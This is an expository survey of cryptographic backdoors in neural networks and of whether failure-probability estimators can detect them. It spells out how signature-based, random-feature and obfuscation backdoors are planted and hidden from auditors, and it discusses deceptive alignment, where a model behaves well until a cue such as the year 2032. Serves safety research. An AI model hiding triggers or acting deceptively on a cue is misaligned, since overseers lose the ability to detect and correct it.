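# Undetectable backdoors and the estimation of hidden failures in neural networks

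## Estimating how often a network fails, and what a backdoor is

A backdoor in a neural network is a modification that makes the network behave differently on inputs carrying a secret signal, called the trigger, and normally on all others. Someone who trains a network for a client can plant one. In 2022 four cryptographers proved that, for certain training methods and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even if it reads all of the network's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the network computes. The theorem seems to cast doubt on separate research that aims to calculate from a network's weights how often it will fail catastrophically, including failures too rare to turn up in testing. If inspecting the weights cannot reveal a failure, it is unclear how useful an estimate based on them could be.

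### The failure probability

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets up the estimation problem with an AI engineering assistant. (The center is a non-profit that does theoretical research on the safety of AI systems.) A user gives the assistant, M, a project description x, and M returns a suggested action, M(x). Most suggestions are harmless, but some could cause harm on a large scale, such as a plan that ends in a doomsday device. A second program, the catastrophe detector C, labels an action 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The project descriptions come from a probability distribution D, which might describe ordinary requests or the output of a team that is trying to provoke a disaster. The failure probability is then

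P[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn at random from D.

Nobody yet knows how to build a good C. The center's default plan is to use a weaker but trusted AI system that has more time than M, can question M about each part of its proposal, and can run experiments. Such a detector could still have blind spots or raise false alarms. The debate over backdoors assumes an adequate C, which leaves a purely mathematical question about the combined program. Even though C could check each action before it takes effect, an estimate is needed because C may take far more computation to run than M, and because blocking an action is itself dangerous in some emergencies.

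The choice of D matters as much, because a network can have a tiny failure probability on last year's requests and a large one on next year's. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, an experimental paper on the same problem, argues that very small probabilities matter because a change in the inputs can make a rare behaviour much more common.

The obvious way to measure the failure probability is to run the assistant on many inputs from D and count the failures. Suppose the true value is one in a trillion and the testers can do a million runs. The chance that at least one run fails is about one in a million, so the testers will almost certainly count no failures and report an estimate of zero. From a million runs without a failure, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure probability is below about three in a million, which is three million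 times the true value. If the assistant is then used a trillion times after release, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent.

Testers can do better than blind sampling by searching for inputs that cause failures. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the failure more common, then reweights the count to correct for the change. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports that, in small language models, importance sampling gave better estimates than methods that extrapolate from a network's internal activity. But importance sampling still has to find some failing inputs, or its estimate will also be zero.

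The alternative is to reason from how the network works. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a statement of the research programme from 2025, offers a deliberately simple case. Someone studies the internals of C and finds that it outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold of the proposed action. The structure of M and D shows, further, that the three conditions are independent. If each holds one time in a million, the failure probability is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to meet a single failure. Measuring the conditions one at a time needs roughly a million runs each, three million in all, and nobody ever has to see the three hold together. (Both counts are only large enough to expect a single hit, so a steady figure costs several times more either way.)

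The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always held together, the true failure probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. The center gives a small example of the same error, using a circuit on three random bits that outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each half holds with probability 1/4, so multiplying gives 1/16, but the true probability is 1/8 because x₂ appears in both halves. A saboteur who wanted to fool an estimator would look for a correlation like this one and make it harder to find.

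Here, an *estimator* is an algorithm that takes a network's weights and an input distribution and returns a failure probability. A *mechanistic* estimate is deduced from the network's structure, not generalised from the outcomes of sampled runs. The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it has an example that shows the difference. Suppose a rough structural argument predicts that a network with n-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred tested inputs but doesn't extend their result to the others without a structural reason. This looks perverse for an ordinary network, but more sensible for one whose good behaviour under test may be a poor guide to its behaviour on other inputs.

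### Backdoors and undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) begins with the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for loan decisions. The network does well on cases the bank has held back for testing. But the company has built it so that a slight change to any application, say in the least significant bits of the sum requested, turns a refusal into an approval, and it sells this service to applicants.

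The formal version has three algorithms. *Train*, the honest procedure, returns a classifier h that labels each input +1 or −1. *Backdoor*, the dishonest procedure, returns a classifier h* and a secret *backdoor key*. *Activate* takes any input x and the key and produces a nearby input x′, called a trigger, for which h*(x′) = −h*(x). *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "trigger" more broadly. There, the trigger can be one particular input, and the attacker may change the network in any way. For the engineering assistant, the triggers that matter are those on which C(M(x)) = 1.

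Undetectability concerns whether an observer who receives one network can tell which of the two training procedures made it. Both procedures use random numbers, so each produces a distribution of possible networks. Cryptographers compare such distributions using a security parameter n, which sets how hard the cryptography is to break and is typically the length of a secret key. An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time is at most some polynomial in the size of the problem, so an algorithm that takes n³ steps is efficient and one that takes 2ⁿ steps is not. A quantity is *negligible* if, as n grows, it eventually falls below one over any polynomial in n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰ is not. Two distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if, for every efficient test, the probability of answering "backdoored" differs between them by a negligible amount. An observer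 with unlimited time might still tell them apart.

Whether a backdoor can be detected depends heavily on how much the observer can see. An observer with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while one with white-box access also has the architecture and all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve black-box undetectability for any network using a digital signature, and white-box undetectability for particular training methods by tampering with the random numbers that training uses. The white-box guarantee is the relevant one for an estimator that reads the weights.

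### Four different tasks

Research on backdoors deals with several problems that sound alike, and a proof that one of them is infeasible can leave another untouched.

| Task | What the solver receives | What the solver must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a trigger | a network | an input that activates the backdoor |
| Deciding whether a network contains a backdoor | a network | yes or no |
| Runtime detection | a network and one input | whether that input is a trigger |
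| Estimating the failure probability | a network and a distribution D | a number between 0 and 1 |

The signature construction of Goldwasser and colleagues makes it infeasible for anyone with only black-box access and no key to find even one input on which the original and backdoored networks differ. Their white-box constructions make it infeasible to decide whether a network contains a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues turned to runtime detection for this reason, since whoever judges a particular input has evidence, the input itself, that someone examining only the network lacks.

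One can estimate how often a network fails without knowing an input that triggers the failure. Suppose a network computes SHA-256, a hash function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits, and one particular string counts as a catastrophe. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that yields that string. Yet, as the Alignment Research Center points out, the probability of a given output is easy to estimate if one treats the hash as random. Here the estimate is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, and it can be calculated without running the network.

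Estimating how often a network fails is closely related to deciding whether it has a backdoor. If networks with a backdoor fail noticeably more often than clean ones, one can detect a backdoor by accurately estimating the failure probability and checking whether it is high.

### The objection

Goldwasser and colleagues draw a conclusion of this kind about adversarial robustness, the property that a small change to an input does not flip the output. Suppose an ideal training algorithm always produces perfectly robust classifiers. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in that algorithm, then there is a backdoored classifier that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the robust one, even though a small change to any input can flip its output. Any efficient procedure that certifies the robust classifier would therefore also certify the backdoored one. Goldwasser and colleagues call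 this "a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying adversarial robustness".

The argument carries over from certificates to numbers. Let G be any efficient estimator, and suppose that on D every clean network has a failure probability below some threshold t and every backdoored network has one above it. Running G and comparing its answer with t is itself an efficient test. Because the two kinds of network are computationally indistinguishable, G's answer must land above t equally often for both, up to a negligible difference. Write e₁ for the probability that G wrongly puts a clean network above t, and e₂ for the probability that it wrongly fails to put a backdoored network above t. Then

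e₁ + e₂ ≥ 1 − (a negligible amount).

The estimator G gives essentially the same answer for a clean network and its backdoored counterpart, so it must be wrong about one of them. It can avoid false alarms on almost all clean networks only by missing almost every backdoor. If it catches almost every backdoor, it also flags almost every clean network, which makes it useless for choosing between models.

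The argument uses no fact about how G works, so it applies to mechanistic estimators as much as to sampling, and to methods that nobody has invented yet. A larger computing budget does not help as long as the running time stays polynomial. The size of the error depends on how far apart the two true failure probabilities are on D, and the argument assumes this gap is large enough.

People who work on estimation accept much of this argument. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's research, concedes that there may be no efficient way to tell whether a backdoor is present, so an estimator might need advice that points it out. The argument covers only algorithms that start from the weights and D, so it would not apply to an estimator given such advice. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of Hilton's colleagues, considers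 an adversary who rewrites a network so that its finished weights reveal nothing beyond its input-output behaviour, and grants that standard mechanistic analysis "would be hopeless in the worst case".

### Models that behave well until they see a cue

The bank's opponent is a dishonest company, but much of the interest in estimation comes from *deceptive alignment*, a case with no human opponent in which a model might behave well in training so that it can behave differently later. Hilton gives the example of a model that works out the current year from the documents it receives. It behaves as its developers want until 2032, then does something else entirely.

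To catch this by testing, the developers would have to write documents that pass for 2032, and a capable model might notice a detail that does not fit, such as an implausible president. With an estimator, they can instead randomise the president's name and every other detail they cannot guess. The resulting distribution D contains a convincing document, though the developers could not identify it. Suppose three neurons, identifiable from the weights, each check one detail, and the bad behaviour follows when all three fire. The estimator can treat them like the three conditions in the earlier example and report a small but positive probability, even if no one has produced the document.

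The estimate need not be very accurate to be useful. Even a model that is good at recognising tests should occasionally mistake a test for real use, so the Alignment Research Center expects such a model to have a much higher failure probability than a benign one, even if both probabilities are small. This expectation does not hold if the model can fail in a way that C does not detect, or if it fails only on an input that D leaves out.

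The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* makes the connection with cryptography explicit. A reliably well-behaved model corresponds to the original network, the deceptive model to the backdoored one, the cue (the year 2032, in Hilton's example) to the trigger, and the training process to the attacker. Under this analogy, the white-box theorem suggests that it may be infeasible to determine whether a given model is deceptive, and the objection above applies to any estimate of how often the model will fail.

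The weakest part of the analogy is the attacker. Ordinary training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors. It involves no secret key and is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the constructions in the proofs. The center does not think this settles the matter, because most trained networks remain opaque to the researchers who study them, and so are obfuscated in a looser sense. The trigger is also a poor match, but this mismatch hurts the defender, because some proven defenses rely on a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model's cue would depend on its careful reasoning about its situation.

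Developers have one advantage over the bank, in that they can watch all of training, but how much this helps depends on whether training reveals the backdoor. The white-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues holds even when the client learns which random numbers went into training, because the attacker tampers with those numbers when generating them. A developer who generates the numbers honestly prevents this kind of tampering, but a deceptive model could still acquire its cue later, during training.

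## A backdoor opened by a digital signature

An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling how the network is trained. In the first construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the company in the bank example takes a trained loan classifier and, without needing its training data, attaches a small circuit that checks each application for a hidden mark. The classifier decides as before unless the mark is present, in which case the circuit overrides it and returns the decision the company wants. The difficulty is choosing a mark that the company can add to any application but nobody else can produce.

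### The exact definition

Activate turns an input x into a nearby trigger x′ that h*, the backdoored classifier, labels the other way. The formal definition makes "nearby" exact by fixing a way of measuring the distance between two inputs, and a bound γ on how far Activate may move an input. For every x in some stated set,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ.

Without the bound, Activate could replace a refused application with somebody else's approved one, and almost any classifier would count as backdoored. Some networks return a score between −1 and 1 instead of a label. For these, Activate also takes a target, +1 or −1, and the score at x′ must be within a stated margin of that target.

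The conditions so far allow a backdoor to be obvious. If a classifier approved every application for a sum ending in 7, any refused applicant could use that as a backdoor, but the bank would soon notice. Undetectability is a further condition, and it must hold for every data distribution.

### A checksum and its weakness

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a version that needs no cryptography. The company picks a number n, say 2,048, much smaller than the number of entries in an input. It splits the entries into n groups and draws a secret string v of n random bits. To check an input, the added circuit counts the non-negative entries in each group and outputs 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. The mark is present if these n bits equal v.

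Suppose there are three groups and v = 101. An input with 3, 5 and 2 non-negative entries in its groups gives the bits 110. Flipping the sign of one entry in the second group and one in the third changes the bits to 101, so the input carries the mark. At most n sign flips are needed, and they leave the size of every entry unchanged. The company also reserves one entry whose sign sets the output whenever the mark is present, so Activate changes at most n + 1 entries. A neural network can carry out the whole procedure because threshold units can act as AND, OR and NOT gates.

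For any fixed input, the chance that a randomly drawn v matches it is 2⁻ⁿ. A tester who knows nothing about v and tries q inputs therefore finds a match with probability at most q/2ⁿ. With n = 2,048 and a trillion tries, that probability is below 10⁻⁶⁰⁴. The checksum is thus already enough to hide the backdoor from someone who can only query the network.

This backdoor fails against anyone who can read the network or collect triggers. A reader of the network can find v in the added circuit and make triggers at will. A customer of the company who never sees the network can still learn v from the triggers. One trigger is enough if he knows the groups, because its n parities are v. Otherwise, he can collect more triggers and solve for the groups with linear algebra, since every trigger satisfies the same n parity equations. He could then sell approvals himself. These attacks work because the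 network needs the secret v to check the mark, and anyone who has v can also make the mark.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature scheme lets anyone check signatures that only the holder of a private key can make. It has three efficient algorithms. Gen creates a private signing key sk and a public verification key vk. Sign uses sk to compute a signature σ on a message m. Verify takes vk, m and σ, and accepts or rejects. For example, a phone holds its manufacturer's verification key, so it can check an update before installing it but cannot sign a new one.

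Cryptographers define the security of such a scheme through a game. A forger receives vk and may request signatures on messages of its choice. It wins if it outputs a message-signature pair that Verify accepts and that it did not receive from a request. The scheme is *strongly unforgeable* if every efficient forger wins with only negligible probability. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and the existence of one-way functions is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography.

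To build the backdoor, the company treats each input as having three parts: a long part w, a single bit y, and a final block σ of n bits, the length of a signature. If h is the original network, the backdoored one is

h*(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts,

h*(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is sk. For a customer who wants a loan, the company leaves w unchanged, sets y to 0 (which makes the output +1, an approval) and overwrites the last block with a signature on (w, y). The signature covers w, so the customer cannot reuse it for a friend's application.

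Activate changes at most n + 1 bits. With 512-bit signatures, that is 513 bits, a Euclidean distance of less than 23. The input must contain enough bits that can change without anyone noticing. A form with a name, an age, an address and two sums of money has few of these, so the bank example works better if applicants also submit a scanned document. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) uses a similar layout, in which the signed message can be one feature of the input.

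### What Goldwasser and colleagues prove

If strongly unforgeable signatures exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and *non-replicable*, which means roughly that seeing triggers does not help anyone make new ones. The proof turns any successful attack on the backdoor into a forged signature.

Suppose an efficient program, the finder, reads the full description of h*, including vk, and outputs an input on which h* and h differ. A forger could then take the verification key from the game, build h* from h and that key, and run the finder, all without the signing key. The finder returns some triple (w, y, σ). Since h* can differ from h only where Verify accepts, σ must be a valid signature on (w, y), and the forger wins by submitting the triple. Because every efficient forger almost always fails, every efficient finder must too.

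The backdoor is black-box undetectable because h* gives a tester exactly the answers that h would until a query contains a valid signature. The tester's advantage in telling the two networks apart is therefore at most the chance of producing such a query, which is negligible. For the same reason, h* must be nearly as accurate as h on the bank's held-out cases. If it did noticeably worse, someone could forge signatures by drawing cases of that kind.

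The finder in this argument had all the weights, so the result is stronger than black-box undetectability in one respect. Even someone who has read the network, found the verification circuit and understood exactly what a trigger looks like cannot produce one.

The definition of non-replicability has to allow for ordinary adversarial examples, small changes to an input that flip the output without any backdoor, since the original network may have them and anyone might find them. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore compare an outsider, who has only h*, with a customer, who has h* and can also request triggers for as many inputs as she has time for. Each tries to find two nearby inputs that h* labels differently, and the customer may not submit a trigger she was given. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for any method the customer might use, an outsider has a method that succeeds equally often,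 up to a negligible difference.

If the customer's new input contained a valid signature, she would have a message and signature that she had not received as a pair, which is a forgery. Ruling this out requires strong unforgeability. A weaker form rules out only forged signatures on new messages, so it would let her turn an old signature into a different valid signature on the same message, which would count as a new trigger.

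Her pair of inputs must therefore exploit a weakness that h already had, and an outsider can find it too. The outsider generates a new pair of keys, puts the new verification key into the network, and runs the customer's method on it, signing each order with the new signing key. The resulting pair of inputs does not depend on a forged signature, so it also works on the bank's network. If h had no adversarial examples, then every input to h* has a trigger close by, but nobody without the key can find one, however many triggers they have seen.

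### What a reader of the weights can notice

None of this hides the verification circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues say plainly that someone with the model may be able to work out that it has a backdoor, which is why they claim only black-box undetectability here. (Their other construction does hide from a reader of the weights.)

Some signature schemes make the circuit more conspicuous than others, but an attacker can convert any scheme into one whose verification consists of many checks, each on a few bits, followed by a single AND of their results. The new signature contains the old one and every intermediate value of the old verification, and each check confirms one step. This makes the circuit shallow, so it fits beside an ordinary network without adding much depth.

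Goldwasser and colleagues also give an example based on lattice problems, which concern grids of points in many dimensions. The message m and the signature σ are strings of bits, and the verification key contains matrices A₁, …, A_k and target numbers t₁, …, t_k. The network accepts if, for every i, the product m·Aᵢ·σ is within αq of tᵢ modulo q, where α is a constant below 1/2. The check takes four layers. The first multiplies each bit of m by each bit of σ. The second forms weighted sums of the products and applies a sine function, which handles the modulo q step because it repeats at regular intervals. The third tests whether each result is close enough to zero, and the fourth takes the AND of the k answers.

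The result may look more like a trained network than a standard verification program would, but there is no proof that it is undetectable. Sine units are rare in ordinary networks, so someone checking for a backdoor could start with them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later achieved both by combining signatures with program obfuscation.

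A bank that never looks at the weights cannot rely on further training to remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network as three parallel copies with a majority vote. Gradient descent on any loss function then leaves every weight, and therefore the backdoor, unchanged.

### Counting triggers without producing one

Suppose that the engineering assistant M carries such a backdoor, and that a valid signature in the project description makes it propose a catastrophe. Its failure probability on D is the chance that the original assistant fails on an input without a valid signature, plus the chance that the input contains one. The theorem rules out measuring the second probability by searching for triggers. Neither random testing nor importance sampling will find any, because finding one would require forging a signature.

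An estimator that reads the weights can calculate the second part instead. Take the lattice scheme, and let D fill the signature block with random bits. If the entries of the matrices are random modulo q, then for any fixed m and σ that are not all zeros, each product m·Aᵢ·σ is equally likely to take any value modulo q. It lands within αq of its target with probability about 2α. The k checks are independent, like the three conditions in the earlier example, so on average over the choice of keys

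P[a random σ is valid] ≈ (2α)^k.

With α = 1/4 and 256 checks, this is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. If signatures are 4,000 bits long, roughly 2³⁷⁴⁴ different strings are valid for each message. (These figures are for easy arithmetic and are not a recommendation for a secure scheme.) The estimator can compute what fraction of all strings are triggers, because counting the solutions of these equations on average takes one multiplication. It cannot produce a trigger, because solving the equations would break the cryptography.

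Access to a model's internals does not help much if the method still depends on sampling. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), a preprint, argues, similarly to the signature argument, that an environment holding a secret can trigger unsafe behaviour that no efficient evaluator without the secret can distinguish from safe behaviour. As an alternative, it analyses probes that read the model's internals, but by its formula the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the estimated risk. Even with a perfect probe, an error of one in a million at 95 per cent confidence requires about 10¹⁴ samples, and no feasible number would reveal a probability of 10⁻⁷⁷.

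An estimator may not account for this structure correctly, though. In the version where the signature lists every intermediate value of a G-step verification procedure, each step is correct in a random string with probability 1/2. The last value must also be "accept". An estimator that treated this as another independent coin toss would return 2^−(G+1), but once all the steps are correct, the old signature inside the string determines the last value. If a random 512-bit string is a valid old signature with probability 2⁻⁵¹², the correct answer is 2^−(G+512), and the estimate is too high by a factor of 2⁵¹¹. The absolute error is still negligible and happens to be on the cautious side. To get the ratio right, the estimator would have to detect that the small checks together verify a signature.

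A figure like 10⁻⁷⁷ may also be of little use to the bank, since an estimator that ignored the backdoor and returned 0 for this part would be off by just as little. An auditor cannot get around this by choosing a cleverer D, because any efficient program that generated test inputs containing triggers with more than negligible probability could be used to forge signatures. Randomising the details works in Hilton's example of the model that waits for 2032 because they are few and each has a fair chance of coming up, but a signature has no such details to guess.

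The more useful finding is that the model is certain to fail on any input with a valid signature. How often such inputs arrive depends on who holds the signing key. If one applicant in a thousand has bought an approval from the company, then triggers make up one in a thousand of the bank's real applications, and the calculation for random bits is irrelevant. The weights don't record how many approvals the company has sold, but they do contain vk, so the bank can run Verify on its past applications and count those with valid signatures.

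## A backdoor hidden in the random numbers used for training

Anyone who reads the weights of a network with a signature backdoor can find the verification circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that have no such circuit. To plant one, the company in the bank example runs the bank's prescribed training algorithm on the data the bank supplied, and cheats only when it draws the algorithm's random numbers.

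### Random Fourier features

Some training methods fix most of a network at random and train only its last layer. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed one of these, called random Fourier features, in 2007. The network has a single hidden layer of m units. Unit i has a frequency vector gᵢ, with one entry for each entry of the input, and a phase bᵢ. On an input x it outputs

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

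where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The algorithm draws every entry of gᵢ from a standard normal distribution and bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, and never changes them afterwards. It then uses the labelled data to train one weight wᵢ per unit. The classifier's answer is the sign of

w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

Training the last layer is the simple problem of separating two classes with a flat boundary. Some methods for solving it come with guarantees of robustness, and the backdoor works with any of them.

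### Making every unit change sign at once

A cosine changes sign when its argument grows by π, or by any odd multiple of π. Adding a half-integer such as 0.5, 2.5 or −1.5 to ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ therefore reverses the sign of unit i. The company picks a secret vector ω, the backdoor key, and draws the frequency vectors so that ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ is very close to a half-integer for every i. To make a trigger, it adds the key to the input:

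x′ = x + ω.

Suppose ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1 for some unit, so that it outputs cos 36°, or about 0.81. If ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ = 2.5, the trigger raises 0.1 to 2.6, and the unit outputs cos 936°, or about −0.81. Every unit's output changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, whatever the weights are, and the classifier returns the opposite label. The inner products are only approximately half-integers, so the argument works only if the original sum is not too close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues assume this is true of the trained classifier. If it is true only for some inputs, the backdoor still works on those.

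The company can keep the change small. If inputs have d entries, ω has d^(1/c) non-zero entries and a Euclidean length of 2d^(1/2c), where c is a constant the company chooses. With a million entries and c = 3, a trigger changes 100 entries and lies at a distance of 20 from the original. A larger c makes the change smaller but confines the secret to fewer dimensions, which makes it easier to find in a network of fixed size.

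### Why the frequencies look clean

For an untampered frequency vector g and a key ω of length 20, ⟨g, ω⟩ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, so its fractional part is almost uniform between 0 and 1. For a tampered vector, the fractional part is close to 0.5. The tampered vectors therefore lie in thin parallel layers, 1/20 apart, and cryptographers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows ω can see the layers by projecting the vectors onto it, but to anyone else the vectors look like ordinary normal noise.

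The claim that nobody can find the layers efficiently rests on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). The solver receives many pairs (y, z), in which y is a vector with independent standard normal entries and z is a number between 0 and 1. Either every z is uniformly random, or

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (modulo 1),

where s is a secret direction, γ is a fixed scale and e is a small normal error. The solver must decide which. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that, for suitable γ and error sizes, an efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers assumes that no such algorithm exists.

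Keeping only the vectors y whose z is close to 1/2 gives the layered distribution, with ω = γs. To make ω sparse, the company puts the entries of each y in a longer vector, at randomly chosen positions that are the same for every y, and fills the remaining positions with fresh normal noise.

To prove undetectability, suppose an auditor has an efficient test that separates backdoored networks from honest ones. Someone with a list of vectors, either all honest or all layered, could use them as frequencies, draw the phases, train the last layer on the bank's data and run the auditor's test on the result. The test would show which kind of list it was, which would solve CLWE. The honest and dishonest procedures differ only in how they draw the frequencies, so no later step can reveal the backdoor.

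The argument still holds if the auditor has the training data, which *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explicitly includes in what the auditor can see. It also holds if the company publishes its random numbers, because those numbers are the frequencies and phases. The same is true if the company proves to the bank that it ran the right algorithm on the right data.

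### How much the key is worth

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. A customer can find ω by subtracting her original application from the altered one, then use it to make a trigger from any other application.

A more basic problem is that the key may confer no advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the company can, and credits this point to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The scale of the frequencies may explain this. A step of length 1 in a random direction changes each ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of about 1, which is enough to scramble every cosine. The new label should then be nearly unrelated to the old one, so a few random steps should flip it, all of them much shorter than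 a key of length 20. The proof of undetectability still holds, but an honest network of this kind is about as easy to manipulate as a backdoored one.

### A parallel construction for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which are far more common than cosine units. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The honest algorithm again draws standard normal vectors gᵢ, averages the m values max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩), and returns +1 if the average exceeds a threshold set from the data. The company instead draws vectors that vary slightly more along a secret direction ν, a unit vector with few non-zero entries. Their variance is 1 + θ along ν and 1 in every perpendicular direction. To trigger the backdoor, the company changes an input x to x + λν, with λ large enough to lift the average over the threshold.

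If the input to a ReLU is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. An ordinary input of length 1 gives an average of 0.40. If θ = 1, λ = 3 and x is perpendicular to ν, the variance at the trigger is 1 + 9 × 2 = 19, and the average rises to about 1.74. This backdoor can turn refusals into approvals, but not approvals into refusals.

Here too the key adds little. A step of length 3 in any other direction perpendicular to x gives a variance of about 10 and an average of 1.26, because the average depends mostly on the input's length. Either step would raise the average above a threshold of 1. Goldwasser and colleagues say they made no effort to optimise the construction. It is interesting because an auditor cannot find the hidden direction in the weights.

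Finding it is a case of *sparse principal component analysis*, or sparse PCA. Given a list of vectors, the solver must decide whether their variance is the same in every direction or larger along one unknown sparse direction, ν. Computing the direction in which the sample varies most fails with 10,000 vectors in 10,000 dimensions, because chance alone produces directions with a variance of nearly 4, and the variance along ν is only 2. Checking every sparse direction would work given unlimited time, but if ν has 100 non-zero entries, there are about 10²⁴² ways to choose their positions.

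The planted variance must also be too small to show up in single entries. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) require θ to be much smaller than k√(log d / m), where k is the number of non-zero entries. In the example this bound is about 3. With only ten non-zero entries it would be about 0.3, and θ = 1 would no longer meet the condition.

### Comparing the two assumptions

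The assumption that CLWE is hard to solve has the stronger support, because a method that solved typical random instances would also solve the hardest instances of the underlying lattice problems, which cryptographers have studied for decades.

The case that sparse PCA is hard comes from the *planted clique* problem. It starts with a graph of N vertices in which each pair is joined with probability 1/2. Someone may then secretly choose k vertices and join all of them to each other, and the task is to tell whether this happened. Most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this if k is well below √N. This conjecture is only about random graphs, and no reduction from worst-case problems supports it. The problem is also not exponentially hard, since searching all groups of a few times log N vertices solves it.

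The ReLU construction also has a weaker guarantee. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that a detector's advantage tends to zero as the network grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Planted cliques show how this can happen. In a graph with a million vertices, a clique of 100 adds about 2,500 edges to some 250 billion. The total number of edges has a standard deviation of about 350,000, so counting them gives an advantage of roughly 0.3 per cent. If the clique size k is a fixed power of the number of vertices N, below √N, this advantage falls only polynomially as N grows.

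The difference hardly matters for an estimator. The bound on the sum of its two error rates, e₁ + e₂, becomes 1 minus an amount that tends to zero, instead of 1 minus a negligible amount. An estimator that does 0.3 per cent better than guessing would not help a bank that has only one network to judge.

Both constructions apply only to networks with one hidden layer, whose weights stay fixed during training. Developers usually start from random weights and then train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive such training.

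### Obfuscating the whole network

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, removes the restriction on architecture by changing what counts as an honest network. The honest developer trains a network by any method, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The attacker does the same, but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

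The tool is *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites programs so that if any two have the same size and compute the same function, their rewritten forms are indistinguishable. This is not enough by itself, because a clean circuit and a backdoored one compute different functions. Adding a pseudo-random generator can solve this problem. It stretches a secret seed of, say, 256 bits into 512 bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones.

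The usual argument has two steps. The first adds a check to the clean circuit that passes if the generator, run on part of the input, outputs a fixed random string r. There are 2⁵¹² possible strings and only 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so almost certainly no seed produces r and the check never passes. The circuit's function is therefore unchanged, and obfuscation hides the addition. The second step replaces r with the generator's output on a secret seed. No efficient test can detect the replacement, but anyone who knows the seed can now pass the check. Adding a signature check makes the backdoor non-replicable as well.

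The result depends on honest developers obfuscating their networks too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that developers have reason to do this because obfuscation protects trade secrets and private training data. Bogdanov and colleagues reply that such honest models are contrived and that indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. While it remains too slow, a bank could refuse an obfuscated network. Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the definition of an undetectable backdoor to language models and show that such backdoors exist in these models under further assumptions.

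### Deeper and ordinarily trained networks

Three papers from 2026 try to get closer to the networks that developers use. Bogdanov and colleagues allow any number of trained layers after a first layer that stays random. The first layer multiplies an input of n whole numbers by a random matrix A, which compresses it to m numbers. The later layers must not exaggerate small differences or erase large ones. The company picks a secret vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1, and draws A so that Az is almost zero. The network then gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, although the two inputs differ in every entry. The earlier backdoors instead make a small change to the input have a large effect on the output. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close.

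Undetectability here is statistical, so it holds even against a detector with unlimited time. If n inputs are compressed to m numbers, the detector's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million inputs compressed to 100 numbers, that is 1 per cent. An efficient test comes close to this limit, so the advantage is small but not negligible.

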